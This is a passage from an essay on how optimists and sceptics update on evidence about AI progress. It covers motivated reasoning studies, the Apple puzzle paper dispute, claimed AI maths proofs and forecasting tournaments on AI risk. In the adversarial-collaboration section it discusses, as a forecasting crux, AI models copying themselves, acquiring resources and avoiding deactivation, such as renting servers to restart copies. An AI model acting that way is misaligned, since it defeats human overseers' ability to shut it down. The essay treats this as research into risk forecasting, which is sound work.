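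Kahan's team called this motivated numeracy, and suggested that people who are good with numbers work through the figures only when they dislike the answer they see at first glance. A large preregistered replication by Emil Persson and colleagues in 2021 didn't find that the bias grew with numerical skill. So there is no firm reason to think that being good with numbers makes AI engineers or economists more biased than other people, and no reason to think they are immune.

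### Whether evidence backfires

Some researchers feared that unwelcome facts even strengthen the beliefs they contradict. In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported such a backfire effect. Conservatives who read a correction about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that Iraq had possessed them just before the 2003 invasion.

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for the backfire effect in experiments published in 2019, with more than 10,000 people and 52 topics. They picked partisan issues on which backfire seemed most likely, and concluded that it hardly ever happens. People generally moved towards the facts, even when their politics gave them a reason not to.

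Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock reached the same conclusion in 2020, after three large survey experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. For the death penalty experiment, they adapted the materials Lord, Ross and Lepper had used in 1979, but chose at random which studies each person read. They could therefore compare people who had read evidence for deterrence with similar people who had read evidence against it. Lord, Ross and Lepper couldn't make that comparison because all their students had read one study of each kind. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty both moved in the direction of the evidence they read.

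Someone showing biased assimilation can rate an unwelcome study as weak and update less than they should, but still update in the right direction. If both sides move equally far in that direction, the gap between them stays the same. People who complain that evidence never changes anybody's mind about AI may have noticed only that the gap persists.

### Motive or prior belief

People who want gun control to work also tend to expect it to work, because of what they have read over the years, so a study showing that it fails is both unwelcome and surprising to them. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued in 2020 that many experiments on motivated reasoning can't separate the effects of wanting a result from those of expecting it. As in the earlier example of METR's evaluators, someone who follows Bayes' rule should be more suspicious of the method when a result surprises them. Similarly,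 a healthy student whose saliva test reports a deficiency may repeat it simply because the result is hard to believe.

The economist Michael Thaler designed an experiment that avoids this problem. He asked people for their median guess on a factual question, so they considered the true answer equally likely to be higher or lower. He then told them either that it was higher or that it was lower, and that this message was equally likely to be true or false. Since both answers seemed equally likely to them, they should have put the chance that the message was true at 50%. Instead, they put more trust in messages that suited their political party.

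The same design would work for AI. An optimist or a sceptic could state a median for the next model's time horizon, then hear either "higher" or "lower" from a source that is right half the time. A prior belief about the time horizon can't explain why an optimist would trust "higher" more or a sceptic would trust "lower" more.

Most experiments on attitudes to AI have tested how people judge its work, not its rate of improvement. In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery asked people to rate poems by famous poets and by ChatGPT. People gave the poems lower ratings when told that a machine had written them, whoever the real author was. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it outperform a human. Seeing a chatbot blunder may put people off in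 the same way. But people sometimes favor machines. In experiments published by Jennifer Logg and colleagues in 2019, people gave the same advice more weight if they thought it came from an algorithm.

### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested a remedy in 1984, again with students and studies of the death penalty. They asked one group to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror, but this made no difference. Another group was asked to consider, at each step, whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. This group no longer favoured the studies that agreed with them, and their views didn't polarize.

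The likely reason is that most people already think they are being fair, so telling them to be fair gives them nothing new to do, whereas imagining the opposite result is a specific task. But trying to think of many alternatives can backfire. In a 2002 study by Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker, people who had to list ten ways a historical event could have turned out differently found it hard, and came away thinking the real outcome more inevitable. A couple of good reasons for the other side may therefore work better than a long list.

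For AI results, considering the opposite means imagining that the same method had produced the opposite finding. A sceptic who thinks METR's index covers too narrow a set of tasks can ask whether they would have raised this objection if the index had shown a slowdown. An optimist who dismisses a disappointing study because it used last year's models can ask whether they would have minded the models' age if the study had found large gains.

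### Apple's puzzles

Both sides had a chance to try this in June 2025, when Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested five reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one, which takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near somebody else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks. The models had to list every move without outside tools, and a program checked each move.

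Once a puzzle passed a certain size, the models almost never solved it. On the Tower of Hanoi, they began to fail at seven or eight disks. Near that point they also started to produce shorter reasoning, even though they had plenty of tokens left. They did no better when the researchers gave them the algorithm.

Critics who had long held that language models only imitate reasoning saw this last result as the strongest, because a system that understands a procedure should be able to follow it. The paper suggested that current methods may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Gary Marcus titled his post about it "A knockout blow for LLMs?", though he granted that many people also fail with eight disks. 9to5Mac's *Apple's LLM study draws an important distinction about reasoning models* remarked that some of the reactions made it sound as if the paper had toppled the whole industry.

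Other sceptics weren't persuaded. In *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike*, Dubach cites the software engineer Sean Goedecke, who objected that the puzzles test whether a model can follow an algorithm the way a computer does, and that this is a poor guide to whether it can reason.

The best-known rebuttal came within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Claude mostly wrote, made three main points:

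- Long solutions run up against the limit on how much a model can write, and some models stopped on purpose, explaining that they wanted to keep the answer short.
- River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, yet the Apple team had marked models as failing those cases.
- When Lawsen asked for a short program that would solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, the models nearly always wrote a correct one.

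The criticism of River Crossing was correct and serious. Some of the puzzles had no solution, so a model would score zero on them whatever it did. Those scores provide no evidence about the model's abilities, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. The Apple team withdrew those cases, explaining that the puzzle's structure changes at six pairs and makes it "less suitable" for the purpose, which understates the problem.

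The argument about output limits was much weaker. Lawsen's first version got the sums wrong. On the corrected figure of about ten tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks. Eight disks need about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the limit, so the models failed long before reaching it. Lawsen then argued that the models had stopped early to save space. But Shojaee and colleagues report that, with eight disks, the first illegal move typically came at around move 40 of 255, and stopping early doesn't explain an illegal move.

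Lawsen also admitted running too few trials for a proper statistical test. Programs for the Tower of Hanoi are all over the internet, so a model could write one from memory. Lawsen later explained that the paper had begun as a joke and had spread unexpectedly. Many optimists had shared it as a refutation. If a sceptic had published a critique of METR with a basic arithmetical error and an unstated number of trials, the same people would probably have noticed these flaws.

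Rare, random slips that add up over a long solution don't explain the failures either. A model that went wrong on 2.5% of moves would make its first mistake at around move 40 on average, but it would also spoil more than half of its five-disk solutions, which take 31 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five disks almost perfectly, so its error rate must have risen as the puzzle grew. The Apple team also removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of words, and the model still failed at eight disks.

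Later work supported part of each side's case. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) had models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so the length of the solution was no longer a problem, and they still had trouble at around eight disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, models handled more than 100 pairs. These puzzles are easier than their size suggests, because so many pairs need a boat with at least four seats, which allows a simple routine in which two pairs row across and one pair rows back until everyone is over. The Apple team's results on smaller puzzles are harder to dismiss, since some models failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

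Reasoning models in early 2025 could often state a procedure that they couldn't carry out reliably by hand. That was worth knowing, but it was weak evidence about the pace of progress. Any system that makes mistakes will fail once a task is long enough, so optimists and sceptics should both have expected this. A better test of pace would be how quickly the breaking point moves from one generation of models to the next.

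### Ten Erdős problems

Optimists were also embarrassed in October 2025, when Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten open Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand such problems, some of which have gone unsolved for decades. Other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

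GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called the announcement "a dramatic misinterpretation". He explained that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. Both "found" and "open" were ambiguous, and OpenAI's staff had let readers assume the more exciting meaning of each. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. The researchers admitted their mistake and deleted most of the posts.

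Anyone could have checked the claim by asking to see one of the new proofs, as a scientist surely would have if a rival had announced ten breakthroughs in a post. The Decoder reports that Sébastien Bubeck, one of the OpenAI researchers, knew what GPT-5 had actually done but still wrote that it had "found solutions".

Finding forgotten papers is useful, and the mathematician Terence Tao thought this sort of help was AI's most immediate promise in mathematics. But some sceptics took the episode as a sign that AI couldn't do original mathematics. An exaggerated post is poor evidence for that, because companies have a reason to exaggerate whether their models are one year or fifty years away from original research.

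The next claim was harder to dismiss. In November 2025 the company Harmonic announced that its system Aristotle had solved Erdős problem 124, and a proof checker confirmed the result. Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) explains that the problem has two versions and that Aristotle solved the easier one. Erdős had left out a condition in two of the three papers where he discussed the problem, and without that condition the answer follows from a known theorem. Bloom called the result impressive, but not an example of AI solving a really difficult or important open problem.

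Bloom's remark was correct about the one proof it addressed, but people who drew a general conclusion were less accurate. In January 2026 Tao described problem 728 as solved more or less autonomously by AI, with no earlier solution that anyone could find. On 6 October OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* reported that AI had helped to solve hundreds of long-standing problems between September and November alone.

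The people who believed Weil's post still accepted a false claim on almost no evidence, and similar claims later coming true didn't make them better judges of evidence.

### The Riemann Hypothesis before and after verification

There were good reasons to be suspicious when Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November 2026. Anthropic had sold shares to the public the day before. The announcement was a four-page note with no readable proof, and Alpöge conceded in a footnote that his summary of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said in August that it didn't expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof.

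Eminent people had also been wrong about this problem before. Michael Atiyah, who had won both top prizes in mathematics, announced a proof in 2018. Gizmodo's *Mathematicians Skeptical of Supposed Million-Dollar Proof* describes a five-page paper that relied on another unpublished paper. Other mathematicians soon found that the proof didn't work.

Unlike Atiyah, Alpöge had published a complete proof that a computer could check. A Lean proof can still mislead people if its author proved a slightly different statement, as happened with Erdős problem 124, or slipped in an extra assumption, or exploited a bug in Lean. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that before anyone outside had confirmed the proof, James Maynard, a leading number theorist at Oxford, was 98 or 99% sure it was right. He added that somebody still had to check that the code proved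 the intended hypothesis.

A rough calculation shows how such a high figure could be reasonable. Suppose that only 1% of announcements like this from serious mathematicians are correct. Suppose also that a correct one would come with a complete Lean proof 90% of the time, and an incorrect one only once in 10,000 times. The likelihood ratio is then 9,000, which raises a credence of 1% to 99%. The answer depends heavily on how often false claims come with convincing code:

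| Share of false claims that come with a complete-looking Lean proof | Credence before anyone checks it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% |

As AI makes Lean code easier to write, people will probably attach it to false claims more often, so the next such file may deserve less trust on the day it appears. Someone who knew nothing about Lean, and had only Alpöge's word and his employer's interests to go on, could reasonably have kept their estimate close to 1% until they learned what the code meant.

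On 21 November the communities around Lean and Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, certified both the statement and the proof, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported. They had used several independent proof checkers, so a bug in one was unlikely to matter. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) adds that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, found that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The statement matched the one already in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described that formal statement more than a year earlier, so nobody could have written it to suit Claude's proof.

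The 76,000-line version followed on 25 November, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking it the next day. He is also rewriting the argument as ordinary mathematics. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), his draft was 265 pages long and still lacked several steps.

So in early December the proof had been formally verified, but nobody fully understood it. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, hadn't decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. A sceptic who cites the unpaid prize as a reason to doubt the theorem is mistaking a slow procedure for a rejection. After these checks, a credence well above 99% that the theorem is true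 seems right.

That credence doesn't extend to everything in Alpöge's note. He also wrote that the full written proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and news outlets repeated the figure. On 23 November he said it had been a joke. Checking the proof in Lean also doesn't show who had which idea. Alpöge says that he chose the approach and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. This is more believable because a mathematician has an obvious reason not to give away credit for such a proof, but he also works for the company that sells Claude. Without a full record of the work, outsiders should be much less confident about how much of it Claude did than about whether the theorem is true.

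Few people had expected a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis so soon. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi writes that a week earlier the forecasting site Metaculus had predicted 2035. He also quotes Tao as saying, about five weeks before the announcement, that the problem needed "something beyond current AI". People who agreed with either had good reason to revise their views about AI and mathematics by a lot, but less reason to revise their views about AI doing work that no program can check, such as running a company. A sceptic can fairly say this only if they would also refuse to treat an AI's failure in mathematics as evidence about whether it can run a company.

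Some people overreacted. On one betting market, the probability that P versus NP, another of the Clay Institute's prize problems, would be solved before 2028 rose from 5% to above 50%. Zvi thought 5% had been too low but called the jump an overreaction. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, took the proof as a sign that superintelligence was close, according to Omni's *AI-chefen*.

On the same day as the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published a 79-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow and are the subject of another of the institute's prizes. They claim that, under these equations, a fluid that starts out calm can reach infinite speed with nothing pushing it. But their proof depends on a numerical certificate that they hadn't yet released when the paper came out. Until others can check it, the claim deserves a credence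 well short of 99%, even though Alpöge turned out to be right about the Riemann Hypothesis.

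## Forecasting panels that brought optimists and sceptics together

The death-penalty experiments gave students a few pages to read and measured their reactions immediately. Since 2022, researchers have recruited forecasters who disagreed about AI, had them argue for weeks or months, and recorded their probabilities before and after. Some of those forecasts can now be checked against what happened.

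### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and higher is better.

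Both scores reward honesty. If someone believes the probability is p but announces r, their expected Brier score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

which is lowest when r equals p.

The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 0.01% has almost the same Brier score as one who gave it 1%, but twice the logarithmic penalty. The difference between two forecasters' logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between them, so it measures how far a result should shift a reader's trust from one to the other.

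Some reports use a scale that is easier to read. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, the Forecasting Research Institute now converts Brier scores into an index on which coin-flip guessing scores 50% and perfect foresight 100%.

### The tournament of 2022

The same institute, which works with the psychologist Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 people it recruited were superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate on questions about the next year or two, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war, disease and climate. The invitation, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, called for explanations that would persuade others to change their views in the right direction.

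The tournament had four stages. People first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then joined teams that mixed the two groups, and finally read the case another team had written. They could revise their forecasts throughout. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the incentives rewarded both accuracy and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The organisers could not check in 2022 whether a forecast about 2100 was right, so for distant questions they also rewarded people for predicting the other participants' answers.

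Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that AI experts and superforecasters held discussions for four months, and neither group materially changed the other's views. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

The two groups were closer to each other on pace than either was to the optimists of the time. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their forecasts with figures that Epoch used in a model of AI progress. Epoch's range for annual growth in spending on AI training was 34% to 91%, while the superforecasters' was 6% to 11% and the experts' was 6% to 20%. For improvements in algorithms, Epoch's range works out at 1.6-fold to 4.5-fold a year, compared with 1.2 to 1.6 for superforecasters and 1.4 to 1.7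 for experts. The experts included people who worked on dangers other than AI. So the tournament set people who were worried about AI against people who weren't, but most of them were sceptics about pace by Epoch's standards.

### How the near-term questions on AI turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four concerned AI benchmarks or contests, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened:

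| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The median superforecaster had expected AI to reach gold in 2035 and the median expert in 2030.

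The superforecasters' Brier score on that question is (1 − 0.023)² = 0.955, and the experts' is (1 − 0.086)² = 0.835. Both are far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored. Their natural-log scores are −3.77 and −2.45. The gap of 1.32 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 3.7, so the medal is evidence in favour of the experts' forecast by that factor.

A reader who had trusted the two groups equally should now be about 79% confident that the experts are the better guide to questions like this. A reader who had trusted the superforecasters four times as much, perhaps because of their long records, should still trust them very slightly more than the experts. The experts didn't expect the outcome either, so the result is much less decisive than the headline "superforecasters gave it 2.3%" suggests.

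Multiplying all four ratios would give about 65 to 1, which greatly overstates the combined evidence. The four results aren't independent, because most of the surprise on every question came from language models improving faster than either group expected. As with ten benchmarks that jump together, the combined evidence is weaker than the product, and probably closer to 4 to 1 than to 65 to 1.

The experts' lead disappears on other topics. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in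 both AI and climate technology. Perhaps people who study a technology tend to expect a lot from it, and this happened to make the experts' forecasts more accurate on AI.

Across all resolved questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to questions about slow-moving quantities and about unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't clearly beat the trend line. These results give some support to optimists who rely on extrapolation, and also to sceptics who expect little to change.

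Forecasters had already underestimated AI progress in mathematics. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up a contest with cash prizes for predicting scores on four benchmarks over the next four years. The forecasters expected the best model to score about 13% on MATH by June 2022. It scored 50%, roughly what they had predicted for 2025. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, but overestimated it on a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberate tampering. The MATH result came out during the 2022 tournament, but participants still underestimated progress on that benchmark.

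### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

Several critics of the tournament thought its participants hadn't engaged enough. Scott Alexander suspected that many had never properly encountered the arguments about AI, and that a couple of months of discussion, which also had to cover a dozen other questions, couldn't make up for that.

By the time he published this criticism, in July 2023, the institute had already run a smaller project on AI alone, partly to test whether a lack of engagement was the problem. The project was an adversarial collaboration, a study that opponents carry out together after agreeing what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that 22 people took part in April and May 2023. Eleven had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and nine of them were superforecasters. The other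 11 were AI safety researchers and similar specialists, whom the organisers found partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

The project measured beliefs about danger, and the institute called its two groups "skeptics" and "concerned". The skeptics doubted that AI would cause a catastrophe but may still have expected very fast progress, so "low-risk group" and "high-risk group" are less misleading names.

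The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity wouldn't recover for at least a million years. The median estimate fell from 25% to 20% in the high-risk group and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% in the low-risk group.

Much of even this small change was a response to the news. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments had started to take notice. Six members of the high-risk group lowered their forecasts, and three of them gave the political response as their reason. One went from 60% to 30% partly for that reason. In the low-risk group, five people raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

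#### Finding and valuing cruxes

The median member of the low-risk group spent 80 hours on the project, and the median member of the high-risk group spent 31. They argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other group. On each call, the pair had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and the organisers turned 33 of the best into forecasting questions, nearly all of which would have answers by 2030. Participants had ten minutes per forecast, but about an hour for each of four questions.

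For each question, people estimated how likely the event was and how likely they would consider the catastrophe if the event happened. The institute then calculated the question's value of information, which is how much someone expects the logarithmic score of their catastrophe forecast to improve once they know the answer. It compared this with the maximum possible value, which is the expected improvement from learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

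In one of the institute's examples, Alice gives the catastrophe a 20% chance. She sees a 35% chance that AI will be copying itself and avoiding shutdown by 2030. If that happens, she will raise her estimate for the catastrophe to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. The question was useful by the project's standards, though its value comes to about 2% of the maximum.

A second measure, the value of discrimination, is how much closer two people can expect their views to be once they know the answer to a question. A question can interest both people and still leave them disagreeing as much as before, or more, once they know the answer.

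#### The cruxes that mattered most

The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models could make plans to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside a laboratory. The high-risk group gave this a 25% chance and the low-risk group gave it 1%. If an evaluator did reach that conclusion, the median member of the low-risk group would raise their probability of the catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. If none did, the high-risk group would become a little less worried.

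For a typical pair from opposite groups, learning the answer would shrink the gap by about 1.2 percentage points on average, from 22.7 to about 21.5. The 22 participants had spent eight weeks looking for such a question. By comparison, the single question in the invented example of a double crux closed 25 points out of 40.

Even that may be optimistic, because the wording is unclear. A commenter on the project's summary asked what avoiding deactivation meant. A model that rents servers from several companies and starts a new copy whenever someone shuts one down might count. So might a model that breaks into guarded computing centres, which is far harder. If METR announces a result that falls between the two, both groups could claim to have expected it.

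Each group would learn the most if people like themselves changed their minds. For the low-risk group, the most informative question was whether the median superforecaster would put extinction from AI at 5% or more by 2030. For the high-risk group, it was whether at least three of five named safety researchers would halve their estimates of the danger. The median member of the low-risk group wouldn't have changed their forecast at all if they had heard that the safety researchers had halved their estimates.

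#### Why neither group moved much

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason the groups disagreed. When the organisers asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, the two groups' lists largely matched. Both said, for example, that the low-risk case rests on how hard it is to kill everybody and how many things would have to go wrong. But the high-risk group's list for its own side began with the claim that survival also requires many things to go right, which the low-risk group left out when it summarised that side.

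By the martingale rule, someone at 0.1% can't think there is more than a 10% chance that they will ever reach 1%, so no question about the 2020s could be expected to move the low-risk group far. The rule doesn't explain why the group started at 0.1%, which Rosenberg and colleagues trace to broader habits of thought. The low-risk group assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The high-risk group started from the fact that when a more intelligent species arrives, less intelligent ones often die out.

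Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* argued over the point about theory. One suggested that people who predict a break with history need a theory because they can't use history as evidence, so the difference might come from the positions rather than the people who hold them. Another agreed but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that it is a bad sign when an argument fails to persuade a group of proven forecasters. Both points seem right. The same disagreement could arise about the pace of AI progress, since a sceptic can cite how slowly earlier technologies spread, while an optimist who expects AI to speed up its own development has to explain how.

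Most adversarial collaborations end without a winner. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) reports on surveys and interviews with 29 scholars from 13 such projects, in which the usual result was a better understanding of the problem. All 13 projects had been completed, so the results across all attempts, including abandoned ones, are probably worse.

### What the two groups expected about pace

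The questions the participants answered along the way say more about the pace of progress than the headline figures do. These are the median forecasts:

| Event | High-risk group | Low-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| The question on AI coding, by 2030 | 65% | 70% |
| AI solves novel maths problems by 2030 | 10% | 20% |
| AI alone writes five published review articles and five top-ten apps by 2030 | 20% | 5% |
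| US economy grows at least 4% a year on average, 2023 to 2030 | 25% | 10% |
| Economic growth above 15% in some year before 2070 | 43% | 2% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |

The sceptics of AI risk expected slightly more of AI in coding and mathematics than the people who feared it did. After the proofs of 2026, both groups' figures for mathematics look far too low. If the institute counts the mathematics question as a yes, the result will favour the sceptics by 2 to 1.

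The groups disagreed about what such systems would do to the world. The biggest gap in the table is on explosive economic growth. They disagreed just as sharply about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with median answers of 2045 and 2450. As another reader pointed out, that last question is hard to interpret because the answer depends on whether it counts if people willingly let AI advisers they trust make decisions. Still, the pattern resembles the joint statement that *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" issued two years later. In both cases, the two sides roughly agreed about the next few years and disagreed about what would follow.

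Some of the usual arguments about pace had no bearing on the dispute about danger. The median person in each group would not have changed their view of the danger after learning that the American economy had grown by 4% a year, or that AI had written those articles and apps. Several people explained that 4% growth wouldn't be very surprising, since the American economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s. A faster or slower year for AI is unlikely to settle the argument about catastrophe.

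### Panels that answer again and again

In 2025 the institute launched a longitudinal panel that repeatedly surveys experts and a group of superforecasters, because a single tournament can't show how forecasters respond to new evidence. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports a set of the panel's AGI forecasts. It defines AGI as a system better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel's median forecast was an 80% chance that most of its members would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

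The 2050 date depends on an assumption that the experts gave an 80% chance of being true. Their answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), and the date by which they think AGI is more likely than not is later.

Nobody can check those dates for a long time, but the panel's benchmark forecasts can be checked much sooner. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, also from 2026, the institute said that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A single forecaster who accepted that they were underestimating progress would have to raise their forecasts at once. This is harder for a panel, because each member can assume that the others are the ones underestimating it.

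#### The surveys by AI Impacts

AI Impacts, a research group, runs the largest surveys of AI researchers. In 2023 it surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences. Their median forecasts were 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues note that the first date was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, and the second 48 years earlier.

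The 69-year gap between the two dates is strange, because machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation made up of those tasks. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that the second milestone requires businesses to adopt the technology as well as researchers to invent it. But the survey defined full automation as the point when machines *could* do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and it told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. Much of the gap probably arose because respondents pictured a job differently from a task, so it is weaker evidence than it seems for the view that researchers expect a long delay between AI's abilities and its economic effects.

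Smaller changes in wording also affect the answers. The survey asked some people for the year by which an event would be 50% likely, and others for its probability by a given year. Differences in framing like this can move the median by 10 to 15 years, about as much as it moved between 2022 and 2023. The move between surveys is still informative, because AI Impacts kept its wording largely the same. The 13-year shift is therefore better evidence for an optimist to cite than the 2047 date, and the 2116 date a sceptic might cite is the weakest evidence of the three.

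A single number from each person also doesn't show how much they know. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. Only one side definitely has a star, but up to four sides could have one. Someone might answer 1/6 when asked how confident to be that a star will come up, and 4/6 when asked whether a star *could* come up. The centre recommends methods that report both figures. For AI, that would distinguish a forecaster who has good reasons for 30% from one who has no idea and picks 30% because it sounds moderate. However, a wide range is hard to score, so a forecaster who always gives one can never do badly.

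### Benchmarks, growth and conformity

Forecasters who underestimate progress on benchmarks may still be right about the economy. Predicting a score on MATH requires judging how quickly laboratories will improve their models, while predicting economic growth also requires judging how quickly firms will reorganise, what regulators will allow, and which tasks will become bottlenecks. The superforecasters who gave the Olympiad medal a 2.3% chance could have misjudged how quickly models would improve and been right about the other factors, though it would be hasty to assume so. Nobody has yet checked this with forecasts from the same people, because the tournament's main economic questions, such as how many people in rich countries will be in the labour force, won't have answers until 2030.

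The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between how accurate people were on the tournament's 38 resolved questions and how dangerous they thought AI would be by 2100. The short-run results therefore give no reason to trust one side's view of the distant future over the other's.

Agreement on a panel may come partly from conformity. Both groups in the adversarial collaboration said they would learn most from seeing their own colleagues change their minds. Rosenberg et al. think the more likely reason is sensible deference, since people with trusted judgement who change their minds have probably seen something new, but they admit they can't rule out social influence. A forecaster can guard against it by asking why the colleagues changed their minds and judging those reasons directly.

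Conformity doesn't seem to have been very strong in that project, even after participants had spent eight weeks as a team. At the end, estimates in the low-risk group still ranged from 0.0001% to 2%, a factor of 20,000, and those in the high-risk group from 2.4% to 55%. The most worried member of the low-risk group was closer to the least worried member of the high-risk group than to most of their own group. The medians of 0.12% and 20% don't show how much the members of each group disagreed.

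The tournament's next large batch of questions will be resolved in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by only 1.09 to 1, and neither side will have much reason to change its view.

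## Public forecasts, bets and admissions of error

Few people who argue about AI ever sit on a forecasting panel, but many of them make predictions in public, and readers can watch what they do when a prediction fails. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock described how 284 experts on politics and economics behaved in that position. Those who had been wrong usually kept more faith in their theories than their own earlier answers allowed. They defended themselves in seven ways:

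- The conditions for the forecast never came about.
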